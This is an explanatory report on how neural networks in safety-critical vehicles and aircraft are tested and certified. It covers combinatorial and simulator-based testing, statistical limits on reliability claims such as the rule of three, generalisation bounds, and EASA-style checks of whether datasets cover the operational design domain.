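Before testers can build an array, they have to choose the conditions and their values. Sahu and Carlan describe one aid, CV-HAZOP, in which engineers combine physical quantities with guide words. For instance, combining the intensity of a light source with the word "more" suggests that lit objects might be overexposed. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that testers also have to divide continuous quantities into a finite set of values. If they divide the height of the sun into four bands, their tests may miss a failure that occurs only when the sun is exactly in line with the road. Once the array is built, testers find or make an image for each row, skip rows that cannot occur in reality, and compare the network's outputs with the correct answers.

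The method assumes that failures depend on only a few conditions at once. NIST's explanation, last updated in 2008, cites studies in which testing combinations of at most six settings was enough to find all the errors in most ordinary software. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that combinatorial methods for networks aim for coverage but don't predict how the combined conditions will affect the network.

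Wan and Wang's experiment shows how much this can matter. They had run all 400 combinations for every question, so they could check how many of the vulnerable questions a tester would have found with only 25 combinations. The four factors in each combination were the kind and strength of the change to the photograph and the kind and strength of the change to the wording. With five kinds of change to the photograph and five to the wording, 25 is the smallest number of tests that covers every pair of values.

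| How the 25 combinations were chosen | Vulnerable questions found in the Qwen models |
|---|---|
| Covering arrays for pairs | 53–57% |
| The strongest changes first | 65–68% |
| Combinations that had caused failures in other models | about 80% |

The covering arrays did worst of the three, probably because many failures depended on all four factors. Covering every triple would take at least 100 tests, and covering all four factors together takes the full 400. The best order came from complete test results for other models, so someone had to run those tests first. That order also worked on photographs that Wan and Wang had not used to derive it. A tester who has such results would benefit from using them, while one without them might still prefer an array to picking combinations by habit.

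Some researchers apply combinatorial testing to the objects in a picture rather than to the weather. Guo and colleagues describe LV-CIT, a method that combines objects with known labels into composite images until the images cover every required combination of labels. The tester knows the right answer for each image because a program assembled it from these objects. But a cyclist pasted into a street may have the wrong size or shadow, and the network may respond to that error instead of to the cyclist.

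### Searching a simulator for failures

A driving simulator can place the cyclist more convincingly and also supplies its own labels. It lets testers search for failures instead of choosing all the tests in advance. They express the requirement as a number that falls as the car gets closer to violating it. A search program runs a scene, changes it and runs it again, keeping the changes that lower the number.

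Emergency braking shows why a numerical test result is better than pass or fail. At 70 km/h, a car that decelerates at 7 metres per second squared needs about 27 metres to stop. If it starts braking four seconds before impact, it has 78 metres and stops with 51 to spare. Suppose the program dresses the simulated pedestrian in dark clothes and the detector reacts only at 50 metres, which leaves a margin of 23. The program then lowers the sun as well, and the margin shrinks to 8. When it also turns the pedestrian sideways, the detector reacts at 24 metres and the car hits the pedestrian. The first three scenes would all have counted as passes, but the program used the shrinking margin to decide where to look next. Testers can also use neuron coverage to guide a search, but it is a much less direct sign of danger than the distance to a pedestrian.

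Colours and vehicle types have no scale along which a program can take small steps. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) describes a tool, Sim-ATAV, that therefore uses a covering array for such discrete settings and a search for the continuous ones. The paper warns that a fault may appear only with a larger combination of settings than the array covers, so testers usually combine arrays with other techniques, such as random sampling.

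A failed search is weak evidence of safety, because the program may have got stuck in a region where every small change makes the scene easier and missed a crash elsewhere. A successful search shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen. Testers sometimes call the results "corner cases", but Houben and colleagues note that researchers use this term in different ways, some for any wrong output.

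An assessor should also be able to rerun the failing scene, which requires a record of the simulator version, the settings and any random numbers. In *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, Zhang and Li (2020) reviewed 83 papers from 2011 to 2018 and found little work on repeatability and none that focused on a precisely defined test configuration.

The difference between simulated and real images, known as the simulation gap, is harder to deal with. Houben and colleagues describe getting a network trained on synthetic images to work on real ones as a core challenge. Testing in a simulator has the same problem in reverse. A network that works on the road may fail in the simulator because the skin or shadows look artificial, and developers then spend time on a fault that does not exist. Worse, a network may pass in the simulator because the images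 lack the glare, grime and clutter that would confuse it on the road. Borg and colleagues avoided the gap by building SMIRK to run only in a simulator, so their test results do not extend to real roads.

Test images that look right to people may still be unsuitable, because a network may respond to details that people ignore. Most of the picture questions in Humanity's First Exam use AI-generated images, and people did best on the visual questions, with 84% correct. This suggests that the images were clear to people, but it doesn't show how a network would respond to them. A better check is to recreate scenes from a real car's recordings in the simulator and compare the network's outputs on the recording and the copy. If the outputs often differ, the simulator is a poor guide for that network.

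### Adding the tests that hurt

Testers who already have a set of real images can improve it where it seems weak. Sahu and Carlan, who worked at the safety company Edge Case Research, proposed a method in the journal of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional body. Testers choose a metric of data quality and write down which kind of defect it should help expose. They measure it on the test set and add data if the result falls short of a target. Then they run the network on the new data and keep the new data if the network's performance drops, since a good test reveals a defect. They can repeat the process with another metric, aimed at another kind of defect.

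In Sahu and Carlan's first case study, a network looked for stop signs in a German collection of traffic-sign photographs and missed 3.33% of them. The collection had no label for snow, so they added artificial snow to the pictures, and the network then missed 32.6% of the stop signs. In the second, a network marked which pixels of an image belonged to railway tracks and other objects. Its score was the overlap between the marked and true areas divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes. It scored 57.68% on 1,000 test images, 43.87% when artificial fog was added, and below 5% with random noise.

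The railway images seemed thorough by one metric, because they contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels (99.7%). But the people who chose the labels included sunny, rainy and cloudy weather and left out fog, and the metric could not reveal a condition missing from the list. Sahu and Carlan accept that their process is only as good as the metrics testers put into it.

Keeping data because they lower the score can also favour bad tests. An entirely black picture would defeat any detector but teach testers nothing. Sahu and Carlan also generated sign images to trigger combinations of neurons that the original pictures had not triggered, and the network missed 98.33% of the stop signs in them. With a rate that high, the signs may have been unrecognisable to a person too. Testers need to check that new images could occur in operation and still have a clear right answer. Both case studies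 used artificial snow and fog because collecting real images would have taken too many resources, so the simulation gap applies here too.

A test set made harder on purpose helps find faults, but its average score does not estimate how often the system will fail. If half of the stop-sign pictures had artificial snow, the network would miss about 18% of the signs. If the car drove in snow 5% of the time, and real snow had the same effect as artificial snow, the network would miss 4.8% of them. Developers can keep the hard images in a separate set and report the results for each set.

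### Using the same tests again

Once developers know that snow causes trouble, they will probably train the network on snowy pictures and repeat the test. If they reuse the same test images, these have in effect become validation images, and the new score is likely to be too optimistic even if nobody trains on them. Suppose a team tests 20 networks on the same 1,000 images of pedestrians, and each network would miss 5% of pedestrians in operation. Their scores will vary by chance, and if the networks err independently, the best of the 20 will miss only about 3.7%. In practice, networks tend to fail on the same images, which makes the effect smaller but does not remove it.

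Kelly and colleagues protect their benchmark by publishing only 112 of the 544 questions and keeping the other 432 private. Of the 18 models they tested, 16 came out after they had finished collecting questions. A private set stays useful longer than a public one, but developers can still gradually adapt to it by submitting many versions and seeing each score.

For a safety-critical system, developers can keep old test images to check that faults they have fixed do not return. For the final result, they need images that differ in substance from those already used. Two neighbouring frames of a video are almost the same picture, so a test set made of every second frame is not independent of a training set made of the others. Wan and Wang dealt with a similar problem by keeping all questions about one photograph on the same side of each split. A simulator can easily produce any number of new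 images, but if its fog is unrealistic in the old test set, it will be just as unrealistic in the new one.

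## How many tests would be enough?

Suppose a team tests a network on 300 new images and it gets every one right. The network may still fail sometimes, because a rare error could easily not show up in 300 images. But the team can calculate how high the failure rate could be before a perfect score would be unlikely.

### The rule of three

If the network fails on a fraction p of inputs, it passes one test with probability 1 − p and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

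(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If one test fails, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7. Any network with a failure rate above 1% would have had at least a 95% chance of failing at least once in those 300 tests, so the 95% describes the test rather than this particular network.

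The rule applies to hours as well as images. The usual target for an airliner's systems is less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The target for major failures is about one in 10⁵ hours.

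| Target | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one system | Time with 100 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10⁵ hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| One in 10⁷ hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| One in 10⁹ hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,400 years |

A manufacturer could therefore test for the major-failure target but not for the catastrophic one.

### The argument of 1993

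Two papers from 1993 are the usual sources for the argument that testing alone cannot show ultra-high reliability. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait 1.14 million years on average for its first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

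Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two apparent shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, the trend implied that testers would have to fix 23 bugs before the program was good enough, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have three teams each write the program and have the computer take a majority vote of the outputs. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Networks trained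 on similar data probably also tend to fail together.

Littlewood and Strigini reached their main conclusion by a different calculation. They start with an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure. For this observer, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing thus has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about one chance in a thousand of running for another million. Anyone much more confident than that must have had good reasons for confidence before the test began.

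Computers have become much faster since 1993, so testers can run far more simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but argue that the doubt is then whether the test equipment and the test oracle, which judges whether each output is correct, can be trusted. The oracle is a particular weakness for networks. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a tester who finds that the network disagrees with 0.1% of the labels cannot tell from that figure whether the network ever failed.

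### Driving to safety

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive them 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

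This is the most favourable case, because even a very good fleet will eventually have a fatal crash. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years with the same 100 cars. Less serious events are easier to study because they are more common. Showing that the cars match the reported human rates would take 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash.

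*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such studies use a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection has little effect here because the figure of 275 million miles does not depend on the normal distribution, and 11 billion miles would include about 100 deaths, enough for the approximation to work reasonably well.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not drive the necessary miles before selling the cars. Waymo's fleet has since driven more than 200 million miles, but largely while carrying passengers, which is the use the evidence was supposed to justify in advance.

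### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble operation, and that the system stays the same. Tests of neural networks often violate all three assumptions.

Suppose an hour of video at ten frames a second shows 300 pedestrians for 120 frames each, and a detector either recognises a pedestrian in all 120 frames or misses that person in all of them. The video contains 36,000 frames but provides only 300 independent tests. If the detector gets every frame right, the rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 100, whereas 36,000 independent frames would give one in 12,000. Real frames fall somewhere between these extremes. Even the 300 pedestrians may not be independent tests if they all walked down one street on the same afternoon.

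If tests might be correlated, a long failure-free record can count against a system. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that, in this case, a cautious assessor's confidence should rise as failure-free tests accumulate, reach a peak and then fall towards zero. For example, suppose the system is either good, with independent failures at a rate of one in a million, or bad, with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing every test and otherwise passing them all. A good system would have less than a one-in-20,000 chance of passing ten million tests without failure, while a bad one would have a 99.9% chance. Passing them all would therefore be evidence that the system is bad. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) similarly finds that operational testing can become futile when the assessor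 has only weak evidence to begin with.

The rule of three also requires the test situations to occur in the same proportions as in operation. Covering arrays and searches for failures deliberately change these proportions, so a tester cannot apply the rule to their results. The rule also doesn't apply to a test set collected only in summer if the car will also drive in winter.

The third assumption fails whenever developers retrain the network. When programmers change one line of ordinary code, they can often work out which functions the change affects, though Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can do unlimited harm. A retrained network is a new product, so strictly the count of failure-free tests goes back to zero. This is a practical problem for a fleet that keeps improving. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026)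 finds three software versions in Waymo's crash reports from 11 months.

### How ordinary software avoids the problem

The rule of three also applies to hand-written software, but authorities have certified flight-control software without requiring 342,000 years of testing. An early version of DO-178C, which Littlewood and Strigini quote, sets no failure rate for software because no available method could estimate the probability of errors with enough confidence. They critically paraphrase this as meaning that "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted".

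The other method does supply evidence, although nobody can turn it into a failure rate. A reviewer can see from the braking rule's code why a few tests are enough. Littlewood and Strigini later argued that evidence from good development practice mostly bears on whether a program is free of faults. It seems reasonable to hope that a four-line rule is. SMIRK's pedestrian detector can't meet that standard, because its requirements allow it to miss 7% of pedestrians. Its developers have to show how often it fails, which is why they need so many tests.

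Design evidence has limits for ordinary software too. Suppose a development method has produced ten programs, all of them reliable enough. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer with no other information should give the next program a probability of (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%, of being reliable enough. The remaining one-in-12 chance that it is not reliable enough is too large for ultra-high confidence.

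They recommend designing the surrounding system so that the software does not have to be so reliable. At the time, British guidance for nuclear power assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however well developers built it. Checking that software meets this rate takes about 30,000 independent tests. The rest of the safety has to come from separate mechanisms, which must still work when the software fails.

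### Credit for earlier evidence

An assessor who already has good evidence about a car might reasonably ask for fewer test miles. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculate how many fewer with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian statistics asks for a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify so much detail. Here the assessor states only the probability θ that the car meets an ambitious goal ε, along with a lower limit on what any car could achieve. The method then assumes the least favourable beliefs consistent with that statement. For a run without failures, these are that a good car only just meets the goal and a bad car is only just worse than the claimed limit p. After n failure-free miles, the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is below p is at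 least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose an assessor is already 90% sure that a vehicle's fatality rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. To be 95% sure that it is no higher than the human rate, the assessor needs 69 million miles without a fatality, about a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. The test only has to roughly double the assessor's odds, from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. An assessor who starts out 10% sure has odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles.

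The reduction in required miles depends on justifying the 90% prior confidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, which engineers can verify in the usual way. That may well be sensible for a whole car, but it provides no evidence that the network itself is safe. The advantage also disappears if the car has many fatal crashes. With 43 deaths, an assessor with the same 90% prior confidence would need 79 billion miles to claim a fatality rate 20% below that of human drivers, about 12 times as many as with a standard prior that treats all rates as equally likely.

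The method also lets an assessor use some of the old version's evidence when assessing a retrained version. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly made these calculations more cautious instead of lowering the number of tests. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies records that show when a system failed but not how, for instance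 whether it braked needlessly or failed to brake. It finds that such records can make an unsafe system look acceptable, even when the assessor tries to be conservative. Better records are hard to make because, once a car has braked, somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't.

The most plausible way to reduce test driving is to test dangerous situations directly. If fatal errors occurred only when a pedestrian stepped out in the dark, and this happened once in 1,000 miles, 275 million miles would contain 275,000 such events. Testers could stage those events and skip the other driving. But they would have to know how often the situation occurs, stage it realistically and be sure that no fatal errors occur in other situations. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, used simple models to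 compare testing by scenario with testing by mileage and found that neither is always better.

### Bounds from the training data

Developers already have a large amount of data, the training set, and might hope to use it as evidence. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a network can do on new inputs than on the data used to train it. One of the simplest holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

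true error ≤ training error + √[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here n is the number of training samples, and M is the number of different networks that training could have produced. M matters because some of the many possible networks will fit the training data by luck. Like the rule of three, the bound assumes that the samples are independent and resemble the inputs seen in operation.

If each of ResNet-18's 11 million weights takes up 32 bits, there are 2 to the power of 352 million possible networks, and ln M is about 244 million. With 1.2 million training images and δ = 0.05, the square root, which is the margin added to the training error, is about 10. Even if the network makes no errors on its training data, the upper limit on its true error rate is therefore about 1,000%, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Reducing the margin to five percentage points would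 take about 49 billion images. A tiny network with 100 weights of eight bits each would need only 100,000 samples for a margin of about five points.

The bound is loose for large networks because it covers every possible setting of the weights, including many that training would almost never produce. Researchers have derived tighter bounds that replace ln M with other measures, such as the magnitudes of the weights.

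A separate test set avoids most of the difficulty. The developers stop changing the network before the test, so M is 1, and the margin with 10,000 test images is 1.2 percentage points. If they test 20 networks and keep the best, M is 20 and the margin grows to 1.7 points. But the formula is poorly suited to rare failures. A margin of one in 100,000 would take about 15 billion test images, whereas by the rule of three, 300,000 images without a failure would be enough.

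### What the European studies found

EASA has investigated generalisation in two joint studies with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, and in a later project called MLEAP. The first study, in 2019 and 2020, used a system that guides a landing aircraft by camera. In it, EASA and Daedalean proposed a W-shaped development process, which follows the usual sequence from requirements to tests but adds steps for managing data, training the network and checking the trained network. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on the second study, which used a system that looks for other aircraft.

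Cima and colleagues warn against uncontrolled testing of several models on one test set. They also call it essential to check that inputs in operation match the distribution identified during development, because a guarantee about unseen data depends on that match. The guarantees must also still hold when the network runs on the aircraft's own computer. The studies combine the network with monitoring and with software that tracks objects over time, rather than basing the whole safety argument on the network.

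*MLEAP* (Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, 2024) tested several of these bounds on aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. For moderately sized networks, the bounds could be precise enough to give some confidence that the test results would hold for new data, but they were inconclusive for deep networks. Some measures based on the size of the weights correlated negatively with generalisation, so a developer who used them to choose between networks could pick the worse one.

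Belkacem and colleagues recommend adding other evidence, including statistical tests, simulation and error analysis. They also question what a figure such as 95% accuracy means until someone has looked at the remaining 5%. A network that finds 95% of the damage on an aircraft might miss a few dents and a few lightning strikes, or nearly every lightning strike.

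## How can one check that a dataset covers the listed operating conditions?

The rule of three and the generalisation bounds assume that test data resemble the data the system receives in operation. Developers check a dataset against the conditions listed in the operational design domain (ODD), because nobody can compare it with every input the system will receive. A dataset is complete if it contains every relevant combination of these conditions, and representative if the conditions appear in the same proportion as in operation.

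A dataset can be representative without being complete, and vice versa. Suppose one in 10,000 of the images that a car's camera records shows a snowy night. A random sample of 1,000 images is as representative as a sample of that size can be, but it has a 90% chance of containing no snowy nights. A dataset with 250 images each of clear days, clear nights, snowy days and snowy nights is complete for these conditions, but a quarter of its images show snowy nights, 2,500 times their share of what the camera records.

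### What EASA asks for

The second issue of EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from March 2024, requires the applicant to list the parameters of the operational design domain (ODD) and their ranges, have experts review the list, and specify how complete and representative the data must be. The applicant must then check the training, validation and test data against these requirements, and finally confirm that the test data cover the whole ODD. The applicant must also evaluate the network's performance over all pairs of ODD parameters.

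To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the input space into boxes, with one dimension for each parameter, and counting the data points in each. To check representativeness, it suggests standard statistical tests on simple quantities such as altitude, time of day or image brightness. It also warns that such quantities may describe images too shallowly, because nobody can list every possible background.

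The guidance sets no numerical thresholds for how small the boxes should be, how many points each one needs, or how closely the data must match the expected proportions. There is a reasonable case for leaving them open, since an altitude step that suits collision avoidance would be useless for inspecting engine parts. But a developer who chooses the threshold after seeing the data can make almost any dataset pass. EASA therefore wants applicants to settle their requirements before they choose a technique. In June 2026 the agency published a proposed third issue, open for comments until 12 August, that extends the guidance to more kinds of AI and to advanced automation (EASA, 2026).

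### Dividing the domain into bins

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (April 2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center turned the idea of counting boxes into a procedure. They applied it to VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. VerticalCAS has only five inputs, all numbers or short lists, so it is a much easier case than a camera. The researchers divided each input into intervals, called bins.

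| Input | Range | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the other aircraft relative to one's own | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Time until the aircraft are closest | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | nine options | 9 |

The number of combinations is the product of the numbers in the last column, because each value of one input can occur with every combination of the others. Relative height, own vertical speed and time give 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 combinations. Adding the other aircraft's vertical speed raises this to 6.1 million, and adding the previous advice raises it to 55.3 million. Doubling the number of bins for all four numerical inputs would multiply the total by 16.

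Most of the method's steps reduce this number before anyone counts data. The first is to group related parameters. For example, developers could merge the type and intensity of precipitation into one scale, provided they check that this does not hide a dangerous difference. VerticalCAS has so few inputs that the researchers skipped this step.

Engineers next look for dependencies between parameters. Some follow from physics, and engineers can write them as exact formulas. Others, such as the link between cloud and temperature, have to be estimated from data. An estimated link shows only that a combination is rare, so developers need the certification authority's agreement to leave that combination out of the dataset.

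The third step turns the dependencies into constraints, which are rules for removing combinations. Two aircraft that are 1,400 feet apart in height and two seconds from their closest point cannot collide, because neither can climb or descend fast enough. Stefani and colleagues count a height difference of less than 100 feet as a near collision. In their scenarios the other aircraft flies level and one's own can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. With t seconds left, the largest height difference that still matters is therefore

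h = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 t)

At ten seconds this is 633 feet, so the first constraint excludes all combinations with a larger difference. At about 26 seconds or more, the whole range matters. A second constraint excludes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, for instance when one's own aircraft is below the other and descending.

Developers fix the bins only after this, making them smaller where a small change could affect safety. Here the researchers used equal bins throughout, dividing height into 30-foot intervals. They also reduced two inputs to a single bin each: the previous advice, which mainly keeps the system from changing its advice every second, and the other aircraft's vertical speed, which was constant in their simulations. This brought the total from 55.3 million to 192,000, and the two constraints then cut it by 60%, to 76,416.

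Coverage is the fraction of required bin combinations that contain at least one data point. The researchers already had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations.

| | Before the constraints | After the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations required | 192,000 | 76,416 |
| Combinations covered | 6,455 | 2,001 |
| Coverage | 3.36% | 2.62% |

Nearly two million rows covered less than 3% of the combinations the method requires. Applying the constraints lowered coverage because it removed 4,454 of the 6,455 covered combinations. The low figure is unsurprising, since the earlier simulations were not designed for coverage. The list of the 74,415 missing combinations is more useful, because developers can convert them into heights, speeds and times and run them as new simulations. Developers of a camera system would instead have to find or stage each missing scene.

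The 100% target is also stricter than pairwise coverage, because it requires all 192,000 combinations of bins for the three remaining inputs rather than just the 11,120 pairs. It is unclear whether an authority would require every combination.

### Did the reduction remove anything dangerous?

Stefani and colleagues argue that their constraints keep every combination that matters for safety. Their argument is convincing for the first constraint, which relies on how far an aircraft can move in the time available. If the other aircraft could also climb or descend, engineers would use the sum of the two maximum speeds in the same formula.

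The second constraint is harder to accept because the method no longer requires tests in some states where they could reveal an error. Suppose the pilot's aircraft is 200 feet below the other and descending, with 20 seconds left. The rule removes this state because the gap is growing. But if the network wrongly advised a climb, the pilot could bring the aircraft up to the other's height in those 20 seconds.

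Fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed removed far more combinations than either constraint, but it did so by narrowing the domain, so the result applies only to encounters with an aircraft in level flight. A real collision-avoidance system would also have to cover the other 31 vertical-speed bins.

### What one data point in a bin shows

A combination counts as covered once a single data point falls into it, whatever the network's output was. Stefani and colleagues state that coverage is necessary but not sufficient for safety. They refer to an older model from software testing, in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty part, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches the output. Covering a combination meets at most the first of these conditions.

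One test in a bin is weak evidence. If the network gives the right advice at one random point in the bin, the calculation behind the rule of three lets the tester conclude with 95% confidence only that the network fails on less than 95% of that bin. Showing a failure rate below 1% in every bin would take about 300 tests in each, or 23 million in total, with no failures.

Fewer tests would be enough if the network behaved the same way throughout a bin, but the boundaries it learned in training may not match those of the bins. Stefani and colleagues accept that the network may process inputs from very different bins almost identically, and inputs from the same bin differently.

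The method also cannot handle parameters whose categories have no natural order, such as the type of vehicle ahead. And it gives every combination equal weight, so developers may spend most of their effort on states that rarely occur.

Other geometric measures avoid bins but have other problems. One measures the volume of the tightest convex shape around all the data. New data inside the shape don't change this volume, which also includes any large hole in the middle. Another measure adds up the volumes of spheres drawn around each data point, but the spheres can overlap so much that coverage exceeds 100%.

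### Comparing proportions

To check representativeness, developers first need a target share of the data for each condition. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (August 2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center recommend taking the targets from real operation if possible, failing that from simulation, then from a physical argument, and from expert judgement only if nothing else is available. Developers should record which source they used, because every later result depends on it.

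The traditional way to compare data with a target is the chi-squared test, which EASA also mentions. It adds up the differences between the observed and expected numbers in each bin:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The test rejects the data if the total is too large to be plausibly due to chance. However, for the same percentage difference from the target, χ² grows with the size of the dataset. If the target is 70% day and 30% night, the usual limit is 3.84. A million images with 70.1% day have a χ² of 4.8, so the test rejects them, although the difference hardly matters in practice. Fifty images with 60% day have a χ² of 2.4 and pass. The test checks for any real difference from the target, however small, and with enough data it nearly always finds one.

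Stefani and colleagues therefore use two measures of how large the difference is. Cramér's V removes the effect of size by dividing by the number of samples, n:

V = √(χ² / n)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the target share P of each bin with its share Q in the data:

D = Σ P ln(P / Q)

If 95% of the images show day and 5% show night, day contributes 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.95) = −0.21 and night contributes 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) = 0.54, so the divergence is 0.32. The divergence is zero when the data match the target exactly, and it rises most steeply when the data lack a condition that the target includes. Developers have to keep P and Q in the right order, since swapping them here would give 0.20.

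The paper rates a divergence below 0.05 as excellent, below 0.15 as good, below 0.30 as moderate, below 0.50 as poor, and anything higher as a fail. For V, the limits are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. The researchers set these scales themselves, based on common statistical conventions, and state that the scales are not regulatory limits.

| Data (target: 70% day) | Chi-squared test | Divergence | Cramér's V |
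|---|---|---|---|
| 50 images, 60% day | pass | 0.02 (excellent) | 0.22 (moderate) |
| 1,000,000 images, 70.1% day | reject | 0.000002 (excellent) | 0.002 (excellent) |
| 1,000,000 images, 95% day | reject | 0.32 (poor) | 0.55 (fail) |

Both measures distinguish the harmless difference in the second row from the serious one in the third, which the chi-squared test cannot do. But their ratings differ by two grades in the first row and by one in the third, so a developer could get a better rating by choosing the more lenient measure. The researchers guard against this by requiring both ratings to be good or better.

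The divergence also depends on an arbitrary number. If a bin is empty, Q is zero and the formula gives infinity, so the researchers replace the zero with one in a million. With 100 equal bins, one of them empty and the rest evenly filled, the divergence is 0.08, which counts as good, but replacing the zero with one in a billion would make it 0.15, which counts as moderate. The researchers fix the number in advance and document it, which at least prevents anyone from adjusting it later.

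### Nearly full bins in the wrong proportions

The August study used the vertical system again, with somewhat different ranges, along with a horizontal system that advises pilots to turn. It also had 1.97 million rows of simulation data for these systems. The table shows six of the eight inputs tested.

| Input | Bins with data | Divergence | Published V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to closest point (vertical system) | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) |
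| Relative height | 89.65% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Own vertical speed | 64.35% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Distance to the other aircraft | 100% | 0.02 (excellent) | 0.02 (excellent) |
| Bearing of the other aircraft | 99.41% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) |
| Relative heading | 95.29% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |

Relative height shows the difference between the two properties most clearly. The data covered nearly 90% of its bins, but most of the data points lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target was spread over 2,800 feet in each direction. The chi-squared test would not have helped tell good inputs from bad ones, because it rejected even the time to the closest point, which matches its target almost perfectly.

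The excellent match for time is weak evidence of coverage because the target was an equal share for every second. A simulation that records a countdown at regular intervals produces equal shares automatically, whatever encounters it contains. The poor match for relative height may be less serious than it looks. The target was a broad bell curve chosen by expert judgement, and Stefani and colleagues point out that real encounters probably cluster near small height differences, as their data do. The same data might pass if the target came from radar records.

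The published values of V also look too small. When data nearly match the target, the divergence is always about half of V squared. The 50 images in the earlier example fit this pattern, with a divergence of 0.02 and a V of 0.22. The distance to the other aircraft has about the same divergence, but its published V is 0.02. An extra division by the square root of 99 (one less than the number of bins), which is not in the paper's formula, would produce roughly this gap. If that is the explanation, V for relative height should be about 1.7 instead of 0.17. Relative height would then fail on both measures, and distance would drop from excellent to moderate.

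The study checks representativeness one input at a time, so it can miss missing combinations of conditions. For example, a road dataset could match its targets of 70% day and 20% rain exactly, but have all its rain during the day. Both measures would give a perfect score of zero for each condition, although the dataset has no rainy nights. The completeness check would find this gap. Stefani and colleagues therefore run the two checks in a loop, starting with representativeness, and repeat them whenever they add data.

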